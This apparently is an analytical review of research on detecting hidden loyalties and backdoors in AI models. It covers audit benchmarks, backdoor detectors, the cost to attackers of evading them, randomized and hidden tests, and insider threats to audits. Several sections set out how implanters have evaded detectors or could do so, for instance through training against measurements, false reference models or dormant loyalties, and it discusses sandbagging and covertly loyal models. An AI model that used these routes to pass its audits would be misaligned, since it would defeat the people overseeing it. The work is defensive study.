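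Auditing contests between people are slow, and auditors cannot repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that could repeat the same investigation many times. Their benchmark has 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors. One of these is a loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigates a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior, and succeeds if any is right.

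The agent could always chat with the model. In each test configuration, the researchers gave the agent one more tool and ran it 16 times on every model. Some tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side, with helper | 53.2% |
| First words of the answer, with helper | 51.6% |
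| The same three tools without helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

An added tool sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes did harm. An extra detector never raises an ensemble's miss rate if every test runs in full and any single alarm counts as a detection. These audits did not meet those conditions, because the agent had a limited budget and had to decide what to pursue. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model about a third as often. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

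Separate investigations would avoid some of this loss. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that give in to mistaken users 41 times in 64 runs, compared with 17 times without them. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals 37 times with the transcripts and 60 times without them. If auditors ran both investigations and counted a success by either, they would catch about 74% of the first kind and 97% of the second, assuming the runs fail independently. Running both helps because each does better on a different kind of model, but it also doubles the number of guesses.

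The implanters in this benchmark adapted to one kind of behavioral test. They used a weaker and a stronger method to train every model not to confess, with prompts that had drawn confessions before. They did not train against tools that read activations, but those tools were still less useful on the models with the stronger training, where the agent did between 3 and 4 points worse on average with them than with chat alone. Preparing for one family of detector may weaken another, although the agent's poor use of the tools could also explain the drop.

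The type of implant affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Some models learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations, and they received either weaker or stronger training against confessing it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker training, but only 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On that hardest group, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points, so an implanter who can choose this type removes nearly all the benefit of adding a tool.

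AuditBench added tools one at a time, so it did not test a full stack, and its tools did not include a data audit. All 56 models had an implant, so the success rates do not measure false alarms.

### Tools that make a model report on itself

Newer white-box tools have improved on some of these results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a small add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of models with known implants, then applied it to models from the earlier experiments. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% of the time with the next-best tool they tested. The gain looks smaller compared with the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for their own best tool.

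The add-on also exposed behavior that an audit of the training data might have missed. Shenoy's group built nine models that answered harmful requests in code, using training data that was either harmless or encrypted. The add-on's reports revealed this behavior at least once in seven of the nine. On the two sandbagging models, 33.0% of its reports mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on models that did not sandbag. That difference could be useful over many reports, but a single report would not be enough to conclude that a model sandbags.

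On a copy of the model with the reward-model goal, the add-on revealed 16 of the model's 52 known behaviors, including one that the model had picked up without direct training. Without the add-on, the model reported two. But the add-on's reports never mentioned the goal behind the behaviors. An auditor could thus learn that a model favors Norvik in several situations without learning that it is loyal to Norvik. The add-on also worked less well when the researchers trained it on a model that already contained the implant. In two such tests, the share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. An insider who tampers before the auditors have a clean model to work from would benefit from that weakness.

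*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used a different add-on, which reviews a model's answer after it is complete. On another copy of the reward-model organism, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited the reward model and 4.7% of those that did not. Without the add-on, the altered model reported none of the exploits. An unaltered Llama flagged 46.1% when given only the answers, so access to the model's internals accounted for much of the success. On a different model, the method was 90.6% accurate on kinds of misbehavior absent from its training, compared with 81.0% for simple probes. But because it judges individual answers, it can expose a dormant loyalty only if something in the audit triggers that loyalty.

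No implanter had trained any of these models against either add-on. Dietz and colleagues did try attacks through the prompt, using Petri to look for harmful answers that the reviewer would pass. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reviewer passed no harmful answers. When Petri also targeted the reviewer, it got one through after about four attempts on average. A one-line change to the reviewer's instructions then stopped 50 further attempts on one model but made no difference on another.

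## What evading detection has cost attackers in experiments

Few of the audits described so far tested a model that the implanter had trained to pass them, so their results do not establish what an implanter would have to give up to pass. This is the second point on which sceptics and supporters of stacking disagree.

Evading detection can make an implant weaker or less reliable, so that a model loyal to Norvik favors the company in six tenders out of ten instead of nine. It can also make the whole model worse at ordinary work. The implanter may need more poisoned data, more computing time or a better understanding of the detectors. All of this can raise the risk of exposure, since more poisoned data gives an auditor more to find and a longer job leaves more entries in the logs.

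To make the comparison exact, let U(*a*) be what an implant *a* is worth to the implanter if nobody finds it. The cost of evading a set of detectors S is then

C(S) = max over all *a* of U(*a*) − max over the *a* that pass S of U(*a*),

or the value of the best implant minus the value of the best one that gets through. Adding a detector can only raise C(S) or leave it unchanged. Stacking is worthwhile if C for the whole stack is clearly higher than C for its most demanding member. He and colleagues made that comparison for image classifiers, but none of the experiments below did, so they are better evidence on whether evasion is expensive than on whether stacking makes it more expensive.

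### Detectors tested against an informed attacker

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, found that attackers had to give up a lot to evade a detector called DECREE. It examines image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In a backdoored encoder, stamping a small patch on any picture makes its numbers resemble those of a target the attacker has chosen, such as a truck. DECREE searches for the smallest patch that makes the encoder produce similar numbers for all pictures, and flags the encoder if that patch covers less than a tenth of the picture. When attackers didn't try to evade it, DECREE missed three of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones.

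Feng and colleagues then trained encoders to evade DECREE, with increasing effort. Each row below is an average over ten encoders.

| Effort to evade | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Size of patch found | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 76.2% | 5.6% | Yes |
| Mild | 93.6% | 73.0% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Stronger | 69.9% | 72.5% | 14.0% | No |
| Strongest | 31.0% | 72.1% | 27.6% | No |

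Evading DECREE lowered attack success by about 30 points and ordinary accuracy by nearly four points. Most of the accuracy loss had already occurred at the mild setting, which still triggered the alarm.

The 30-point loss in attack success is probably larger than the minimum needed to evade detection, because the 10% alarm threshold lies between the mild and the stronger setting. If attack success falls linearly between the two settings, it would be about 87% at the threshold, a loss of 13 points. Encoders that close to the threshold would often still set off the alarm, so a careful attacker would have to give up somewhat more than 13 points.

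An attacker can also avoid a detector by choosing a kind of implant that the detector was not built to find. DECREE missed two other published attacks, neither of which was designed to evade it. One of them worked less than 10% of the time. The other used a trigger spread over the whole picture, and Feng and colleagues do not report how well it worked. They also tried two more attacks with picture-wide triggers, which succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than chance with ten categories. Switching to another kind of trigger therefore left three of the four attacks largely ineffective, though the fourth may still have worked well.

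A second vision detector, TRACE, did less well against an informed attacker. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for models that find and label objects in a scene. TRACE examines the pictures a model receives in use rather than the model itself, and combines two measurements into one score. For the first, it changes the background and checks whether the model's confidence stays suspiciously steady, as it does for a false object created by a trigger. For the second, it pastes a familiar object, such as a stop sign, into different parts of the picture, because a trigger that makes objects vanish disturbs the area around it.

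AUROC, a common measure for such scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. TRACE averaged about 0.90 against attackers who did not try to evade it.

When attackers made the least effort to evade it, TRACE scored between 0.85 and 0.94 on three kinds of attack, which succeeded 89% to 98% of the time. When they made the greatest effort, TRACE's score fell to 0.59 to 0.62, and attack success fell to 58% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues count this as resistance because the attackers lost so much of their success. But an attacker willing to accept that loss would face a detector little better than guessing. For the attack that made objects vanish, the greatest effort left the attacker worse off than a lower level, which brought TRACE's score down to 0.58 while the attack still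 worked 75% of the time.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for a defender. It introduces AMDET, a detector for the text half of models that match pictures with captions. In the backdoors studied, a trigger word makes the model's internal representations of all the other words in a sentence alike. AMDET searches for a hidden input with that effect. When attackers trained 75 models to suppress the effect as strongly as the test allowed, AMDET still caught about 97% of them, the same share as when attackers didn't try to suppress it. Attack success fell only from 100% to 97.5%.

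This result is weaker evidence than it seems that evading detection requires a large sacrifice. The attackers had lost almost nothing when the test stopped, so they could have given up far more to get through. The result shows that an attempt with little sacrifice failed, but not how much a successful one would require.

Wang and colleagues also don't report a false alarm rate for this test. In related tests with nearly the same catch rate, about a quarter of AMDET's alarms were false. If half the models in those tests were clean, as in the main experiment, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones. One reason for the false alarms is that even OpenAI's original CLIP, a widely used model of this type, contains features that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them.

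At the low end, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, claim that an attacker who tampers with training code can evade every defense known at the time. They report that their backdoors lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7% at worst, but those backdoors were not built to evade defenses, so the drop reflects only the effect of tampering.

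For many detectors, no experiment has measured what attackers must give up to evade them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to customize a language model. Its detector computes 20 numbers from an adapter's weights without running the model. For each of three model families, it correctly classified all 50 poisoned and all 50 clean adapters in the final test. With no misses in 50, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as those the detector had learned from. Feature squeezing also looked nearly perfect before anyone attacked it properly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that hiding from their detector would weaken a backdoor, but they did not test this and call resistance to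 adaptive attackers an open problem.

### A two-part audit of altered language models

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested a combination of detectors against someone who alters a language model, which is closer to the problem of hidden loyalties than any of the vision experiments. But the audit looks for a different kind of tampering, the removal of refusals from open models so that they answer harmful requests. Copies altered this way appear online within days of a major release, often advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated". They have no hidden loyalty to a principal, and the people who download them usually want the change.

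The audit compares a candidate model with a trusted original in two ways. The activation measurement starts by finding the direction in the original's activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The auditor then measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along that direction in each model, and divides:

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(original).

A value near 1 means that the refusal mechanism seems intact, and a value near 0 that it has gone.

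The weight measurement subtracts one model's weights from the other's and breaks the difference down into separate patterns of change, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on from strongest to weakest. The result is the share of the change that belongs to the strongest pattern,

E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

averaged over many parts of the model. Removing refusals is usually a narrow edit, so it gives a value near 1. The audit's final score adds up how unusual the two results are,

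s = z(−ρ) + z(E),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average.

Each measurement has a weakness that the other partly covers. The activation measurement follows a single direction, so it can miss an edit that removes refusals along several directions at once. The weight measurement catches those edits, but it also reacts to harmless narrow edits and even to edits that make a model refuse more.

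Hurtado ran the audit on 57 models without refusals and 37 harmlessly modified ones, drawn from four groups. To simulate encountering an unfamiliar group, Hurtado set the alarm threshold using three groups and applied it to the fourth, repeating this so that each group was left out once.

| Measurement | Tampered models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 83% | 27% |
| Weights | 72% | 11% |
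| Both combined | 90% | 11% |

At the same false alarm rate, combining the measurements cut the miss rate from 28% to 10%. The sample is small, but combining them did help against people who were not trying to evade the audit.

Adding the scores also worked better than an any-alarm rule would have, where a model is flagged if any one measurement crosses its threshold. With a fixed threshold, the weight measurement alone flagged 22% of the clean models, so an any-alarm rule would have flagged at least that many. The combined score flagged 14% of the same clean models and caught 93% of the tampered ones.

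The two measurements, ρ and E, tend to agree, because their correlation is −0.41 and a low ρ and a high E are both suspicious. Hurtado presents this negative correlation as a sign that they complement each other, but the reduction in misses is better evidence of that.

The combination then failed against an attacker who knew about it. Hurtado trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to get past both measurements while still answering harmful requests. The resulting model comfortably passed the combined test on prompts not used in training. In a separate check, it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful prompts and wrote as fluently as the original. Its score fell from 59% to 58% on a general knowledge test and from 57% to 51% on school mathematics.

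Even those losses may overstate the effect of evading detection, because they were measured against the original, unmodified model. A tamperer deciding whether to hide would compare the result with a model whose refusals were removed without any attempt to hide it. According to Hurtado, public models of that kind lose about as much, so hiding may have added almost no further loss.

Evading the audit took knowledge and deliberate effort. When Hurtado trained six Qwen models in ordinary ways that weakened their refusals, without trying to evade the audit, their weight measurements stayed high. A careless tamperer would therefore probably not evade it by luck. But an amateur could make the necessary effort, since all the experiments ran on a single desktop workstation.

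The evading model's ρ was 1.82, far above the roughly 1 expected of an intact model, but the audit flags only low values. A rule that also flagged unusually high values might have caught it, although an attacker who knew the rule could presumably aim for a ρ closer to 1.

Both measurements also rely on the same trusted original. When the declared original was a model without refusals, both tampered models Hurtado tried passed without any extra training. Adding detectors that used the same false original would not have helped. Accidentally mixing up two clean versions of a model did much less harm. In one case it lowered the weight measurement from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough to raise an alarm. The remedy is to get the original from its publisher, with a signed checksum, rather than trust whoever uploads the altered copy.

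This weakness would matter more for hidden loyalties. An auditor of a public copy can look for the model it came from, but someone inside the developer may implant a loyalty before a clean version of the finished model exists. The auditor would then have to compare the model with an earlier version, and the changes from months of legitimate training could hide a small implanted one.

In another respect, refusal removal is easier to catch than a loyalty. An auditor could identify Hurtado's evading model by asking it a few harmful questions, because it has to answer them to be useful to its owner. If the ensemble included that test, the tamperer would have to either fail it or make the model refuse under test conditions. A loyalty is harder to catch this way because a loyal model can behave well in nearly every conversation and still serve its principal.

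Hurtado did not test how hard it is to evade either measurement alone, so the experiment does not show how much each one added to the difficulty. It also used only one small model. It does prove that an attacker can easily evade this combination in at least one case, which is enough to refute a general claim that combined detectors are hard to evade.

### Why some evasion was cheap

| System | Source | Number of detectors | What the attacker lost | Whether detection survived |
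|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Feng and colleagues | One | 30 points of attack success, 4 of accuracy | No |
| TRACE | Zhang and colleagues | Two measurements in one score | 24 to 31 points of attack success | Barely |
| AMDET | Wang and colleagues | One | 2.5 points of attack success | Yes, in the one form of evasion tested |
| Two-part audit | Hurtado | Two measurements in one score | 1 point on knowledge, 6 on mathematics | No |
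| Defenses known in 2020 | Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Several | Up to 0.4 points of accuracy, before any evasion | No, by the attackers' account |
| Adapter check | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | One | Not measured | Not tested |

A plausible explanation for these differences is how closely each detector's measurement is tied to what the attacker wants. The number of detectors does not explain them, since attackers gave up far more to evade DECREE, a single detector, than to evade the two-part audit. DECREE searches for a small patch that makes the encoder produce similar outputs for every picture. Producing that effect is the backdoor's purpose, so an attacker can hide the effect only by weakening it. The two-part audit measures traces that refusal removal usually leaves in activations and weights, and Hurtado's attacker found a way to remove refusals without leaving those traces.

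Hurtado also describes an edit where hiding the change did conflict with the tamperer's aim. The edit left the activation measurement at 0.99, almost exactly the value for an intact model, but the model still refused harmful requests. The weight measurement detected the edit anyway.

For a hidden loyalty, this suggests that an attacker would have to give up the most to evade tests that measure favoritism toward the principal, provided that the loyalty is active during the test. Evading a deception probe might require giving up less if the model can serve its principal without the activation pattern the probe detects. The attacker may be able to avoid both sacrifices with a loyalty that stays dormant during tests, but the model would then serve the principal less often.

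The results also match the aims of the attacks' designers. The DECREE, TRACE and AMDET papers proposed new detectors and concluded that these resisted informed attackers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were presenting an attack, and Hurtado set out to map where the audit fails. These aims can affect results without any dishonesty, because researchers who want a detector to survive have little reason to keep improving an attack once it has failed. Tramèr's group found much stronger attacks on image defenses than the defenses' designers had. The high costs in the table should therefore count as provisional until someone with no stake in the detectors has tried to lower them.

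Most of the evidence also comes from vision models with fixed triggers. DECREE and AMDET are both based on the assumption that a single trigger has the same effect on almost any input. A loyalty that leaves the choice of action to the model might not have such a trigger, so the results for these detectors are little evidence of how hard that kind of loyalty would be to hide.

### When a weaker implant is still good enough

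Suppose that evading a detector lowers an implant's success rate to 69.9%, as it did with DECREE. If the implanter needs it to work just once and has three independent opportunities, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.699)³ = 97%.

The loss then hardly matters. But if a plan requires the implant to work ten times in a row, the chance of success drops from 97% to

0.699¹⁰ = 2.8%.

The same 30-point loss may be only a nuisance to a saboteur who needs a single unsafe piece of code, but it could ruin the plans of someone relying on many copies of a model to act together in a coup. Real opportunities are rarely independent, so a model that fails once may be more likely to fail again in a similar situation.

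A weaker implant also changes the calculation for deterrence. In the earlier example, with 100 to gain and 200 to lose, an attempt paid off only if the chance of discovery was below 33%. If evasion makes the implant worth 69.9% as much, that threshold falls to

69.9 / (69.9 + 200) = 26%.

At the strongest setting in the DECREE experiment, where attack success was 31%, the chance of discovery needed to deter an implanter falls to 13%. If evasion barely reduces attack success, as may have happened with the two-part audit, that threshold stays at 33%. Even a large loss of attack success deters an implanter only if the remaining chance of discovery is high enough, and successful evasion lowers that chance.

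### How much poisoned data a loyalty needs

Attackers may also need to poison more data, and a loyalty seems to require much more of it than a simple backdoor. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on models that match pictures with text in which poisoning less than 0.0001% of the training data was enough. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and 0.0001% of those would be 400 pictures. Banerjee and Aarne's example of a simple backdoor in a language model needed 250 documents. By contrast, the lowest poisoned share in Lamerton and Roger's experiments with a narrow loyalty was 3.125%.

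If 3.125% of the data is poisoned, an auditor needs to check only about 100 random items to be fairly sure of including a poisoned one, but if 0.0001% is poisoned, the auditor needs to check about three million.

The comparison exaggerates the gap because the shares come from training sets of very different sizes. Four hundred poisoned items are a tiny share of a collection gathered from the web but could be a large share of a small set that developers use late in training. The loyalty also still worked at 3.125%, so the minimum share needed may be lower.

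Part of the gap may last, because a loyalty is harder to teach by example than a simple backdoor. For a simple backdoor, a model has to learn one link between a trigger and a response. A model loyal to Norvik has to learn when to help the company, how to treat its competitors in cases that do not matter to Norvik, and how to answer when someone asks about its loyalties. The attacker may then need more examples for each new behavioral test.

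Other parts of the gap may reflect the training method. The two ways of teaching a hidden behavior in AuditBench may need different amounts of data. More capable models might also need fewer examples if they can use existing knowledge to infer what would serve a principal. Many models in Hurtado's collection lost their refusals through direct changes to the weights, without a poisoned training set. But removing an existing behavior is probably easier than adding a goal, so direct changes may not work for instilling loyalties.

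An insider who controls the training process may need little effort to produce another 10,000 examples. The drawback for the insider is that a data audit would have more to find, which matters only if someone runs one. If behavioral tests force the insider to use more examples, they also make the data audit more effective, so the two together could be harder to evade than either would be alone. None of these experiments measured that effect.

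## What changes when some tests are kept from the implanter

The attackers who evaded detectors most easily knew the detector and could practise on it. Sceptics of stacking expect a real implanter to be in the same position, because insiders know or can guess every test. Supporters reply that a developer can use held-out detectors, which the implanter could neither see nor practise on.

Keeping some tests from the implanter is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the secret is a small, replaceable key. In an audit, the key could be the test prompts, the data used to fit a probe, a detector that nobody used in development, or the random choice of which tests to run.

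### What could serve as the key

Test prompts are the easiest to replace, because a language model can write a thousand new ones overnight. But new prompts of a familiar type offer little protection. The red team in the sandbagging contest trained only on tests like those it expected, and one of its models still passed the behavioral tests. A model with a narrow loyalty may pass without such training if the new prompts never meet the loyalty's activation condition. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the limits of outside tests. A model that recognizes tests in general can behave well on prompts it has never seen.

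An auditor could also fit a new probe to private labelled examples. An implanter who has made a model evade one probe would not know the new probe's weights. This helps only if the different examples produce a meaningfully different probe, and two deception probes fitted to similar stories may respond to almost the same pattern. Bailey and colleagues found that evasion of one monitor often carried over to others. In the sandbagging contest, the rules barred the red team from training against white-box detectors, including the probes that detected Cedar. The probes' success there is therefore little evidence of how they would perform against an implanter who had copies of them.

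A new kind of detector is the hardest secret test for the implanter to guess, but also the hardest for the defender to replace, because someone has to invent it. On AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues' add-on had the advantage of being hard to guess.

A simple experiment could test how much a held-out detector helps. Researchers could train altered models to pass one detection method, then measure how much worse the other methods do on those models. If the others did much worse, keeping them secret would add very little protection.

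### Drawing tests at random

Suppose an auditor has ten detectors and publishes the list, but runs only three, which the auditor picks at random after the implanter has finished. An implant that can pass eight of the ten gets through if all three picks come from those eight. There are 56 ways to pick three from eight and 120 ways to pick three from ten, so the chance is

56/120 = 47%.

| Detectors the implant can pass | Chance of passing one draw of three | Chance of passing four separate draws |
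|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 70% | 24% |
| 8 of 10 | 47% | 4.7% |
| 7 of 10 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 8.3% | 0.005% |

The draw doesn't help against an implant that passes all ten tests. It never catches more than running all ten would, because the full set catches every implant that fails even one. The auditor does less work and gets fewer false alarms. If each detector independently flags 1% of clean models, ten together flag 9.6% and three together flag 3%.

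A random draw does better when compared with three fixed tests that the implanter knows about, because the implanter has to prepare for only those three. In the earlier deterrence example, an attempt was worthwhile if the chance of discovery was below one third. Under the random draw, an implant that passes nine detectors has a 30% chance of discovery, and one that passes eight has a 53% chance. The implanter therefore has to beat at least nine detectors, although the auditor runs only three. Whether nine are much harder to beat than three depends on how much they overlap and how much effort it takes to evade them, so the benefit of randomization still depends on the other two disputes.

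The auditor has to draw the tests after the implanter can no longer change the model, using a source of randomness the implanter cannot influence. An insider who controls the random number generator can pick three tests that the model passes.

### How repeated audits give the key away

Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing every saved version of a model. This helps the auditor if the implant stays the same across versions, because it then has to go undetected under a new draw of tests each time.

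If the implanter sees the results and can change the implant between audits, repetition helps the implanter instead. Suppose each audit report names the three tests that the auditor ran. The chance that a particular test has not been named after k audits is 0.7ᵏ, which is 17% after five audits and 3% after ten, when the implanter probably knows the whole list.

Reporting only "pass" or "fail" slows the implanter down but does not stop them. If one in a hundred variants of an implant would pass a fixed set of hidden tests by luck, an implanter who can submit 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. The developer can limit the number of submissions, change the tests often, or keep the results from the people who train the model, although those people need the results to fix honest mistakes.

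### Why training on a detector uses it up

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a numerical example of what happens when a developer trains a model to pass a test. In the example, 90% of the developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a small change to the weights can turn a fail into a pass.

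If the developer saves the test for the end and discards every model that fails, half of the models that pass are aligned. The odds that a model is aligned start at 10 to 90, and passing multiplies them by 90/10, which makes them even. If the developer instead rewards models during training for passing, only about 10% are aligned by the essay's estimate, the same as with no test, because training changes the misaligned models just enough to pass and leaves them misaligned.

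The essay concedes that a weak test is of little use even at the end. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. It adds that several decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. If a model passed seven independent tests of this strength, the odds that it was aligned would rise from 1:99 to 128:99, a probability of 56%. This is the supporters' simplest case for stacking. It requires that the detectors be independent and that the developer not train on them, since training on them would lose the gain.

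A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that it is sometimes better to train on a test than to hold it back. Training on a test may make it less informative, but may also produce more aligned models, especially early on, before the model's values have settled. In the example above, even if training made the test useless, nothing would be lost if it also raised the share of aligned models above 50%. The reply also points out that companies can afford to discard only so many expensive models, and that their attempts are not independent. The same people work on all of them with similar methods, so each failure is a reason to expect the next attempt to fail too.

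Both essays concern goals that a model picks up by accident. There is less reason to hope that training on a detector will remove a deliberately implanted loyalty, because the implanter can design the loyalty to survive such training. An honest developer who trains a secretly loyal model until a deception probe stops raising alarms could even unintentionally teach it to pass that probe, without the implanter ever needing a copy of the probe.

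### Hiding the audit itself

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies audits in which the provider does not know that its customer is an auditor. A consumer protection authority wants to check a company that trains models for customers. It hires contractors who pose as an ordinary customer and specify the data, the type of network and the training recipe for the company to use. Training runs do not repeat exactly, so the authority cannot simply check for an identical result, which gives a dishonest company room to tamper.

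The study uses a semantic backdoor, in which an image classifier learns to put an unrelated kind of picture into one of its categories. For example, it learns to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". Because this backdoor has no fixed patch for a detector to find, it is somewhat more like a loyalty's activation condition than the usual trigger is.

The authority knows the recipe, so it can train reference models, usually 14 clean ones and 14 poisoned ones. It shows the same pictures to the company's model and the clean models, measures how differently they respond, and raises an alarm if the typical difference is above a threshold. Berta and colleagues tried several sets of pictures. One set was ordinary test pictures. For another, they searched for pictures that the suspect model confidently put into a category even though they looked unlike normal members of that category.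 With the poisoned "horse" model, the search produced images that looked a little like fruit.

They scored each version by the share of poisoned models it caught minus the share of clean models it flagged. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. They then tested against providers that knew the exact detection method and trained their models to get past it. The final test set had 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned ones came from these adaptive providers.

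| Pictures used | Score with no adaptive providers | Score with adaptive providers included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Pictures generated from the suspect model | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The version that looked perfect against static attackers lost half its score, as one might have expected from feature squeezing. The other version held up much better. Its score of 0.72 means that it classified 43 of the 50 models correctly, though one can't tell from the score alone how many of the seven errors were misses. It also worked fairly well when the authority had set the threshold using only non-adaptive models, so the authority didn't have to guess the attack in advance. Hiding also had a drawback for the provider, because the most thoroughly hidden backdoors were harder to activate. The final test included only adaptive models whose backdoor worked at least a quarter of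 the time.

These results come from image classifiers and one family of adaptive attacks, and Berta and colleagues say someone may find a better attack. The experiments also did not test the secrecy. Every dishonest provider in them tampered with the model, but a real one that suspected a mystery shopper could deliver an untampered model. An implanter who wants to corrupt one flagship model also has no reason to tamper with a small job for an unknown customer.

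The authority must control the training recipe so that it can build reference models, which rules out a service trained on the provider's private data. Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. The authority needs to do this only once, since it can reuse the threshold for as long as the test task stays secret. No outsider could do this for a frontier model, but a developer might manage it for a small, late stage of training.

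Disguising the tester is easier to adopt than the other practices. An auditor could question a public model through ordinary customer accounts and compare its answers with those of the copy the developer supplied for the audit. That might expose an insider who showed the auditors a clean model and released a tampered one.

### When one insider can disable several tests

Reliability engineers speak of a common cause of failure when one event disables several backups at once. For an ensemble of detectors, let m be the chance that all of them miss an implant when they work properly, and c the chance that the implanter controls something they all rely on. If that control is enough to defeat every detector, the ensemble's miss rate is

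c + (1 − c) · m.

Three independent detectors that each miss 30% of implants have m = 2.7%. If c is 10%, their overall miss rate is 12.4%. Adding seven more detectors of the same quality lowers it only to 10%. Reducing c to 2% with the original three lowers it to 4.6%, so protecting the shared parts helps more here than adding seven detectors.

An insider who can alter logs can hide both the poisoned data and the login that added it. A false reference model defeated both measurements in Hurtado's audit. For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between replacing a good filter with a worse one and sabotaging its development so that it never works well. Sabotage is harder to notice because there is no good version to compare the filter with. They also worry about swaps of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A swapped prompt could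 contain a backdoor's trigger, and a checksum of the weights would not reveal the change.

A compromised AI model can also make several detectors fail together. If the developer uses it to filter data and score transcripts, one successful implant could weaken both the data audit and the behavioral tests of the next model.

### Dividing control of the audit

Using separate teams is the most direct remedy, since an insider on one team then cannot tamper with every layer or learn every test. But Banerjee and Aarne admit that separation may produce worse filters, and it also makes clues from different stages harder to connect. A developer could make those clues easier to connect by letting one group read all the results while still dividing the power to change each layer, although that group would then know most of the secrets.

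Tamper-evident records protect evidence after someone has written it down. In a common design, each entry includes a checksum of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link. An insider with full control could still rebuild the whole chain undetected, unless someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent checksum. A tamper-evident log can also preserve an entry that was false when written, so developers need several people to approve each change.

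If an insider has weakened a data filter so that it misses half of all poisoned documents, the chance that it still catches all five documents planted to test it is only 3%. But an insider who knows which documents were planted can weaken the filter so that it catches those and little else.

All of these remedies are weaker against senior executives, who can present unusual access as a business need, as Banerjee and Aarne note. Someone the executive cannot fire has to hold part of the key, which is one reason to bring in outsiders.

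### Outside evaluators in late 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for covert misbehavior, argues that such tests support only weak conclusions, because serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally and many risks depend on the company's procedures. By early 2026, some outsiders had more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

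In September 2026 the companies went further and committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Principles* proposes that evaluators use this access to confirm or refute specific safety claims. For hidden loyalties, one such claim might be that nobody could have changed the training data without a second person's approval. Evaluators can check this more directly than whether a model is loyal to anyone.

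Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. An evaluator who fears losing a client may be slow to report a loyalty that serves the client's chief executive.

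OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

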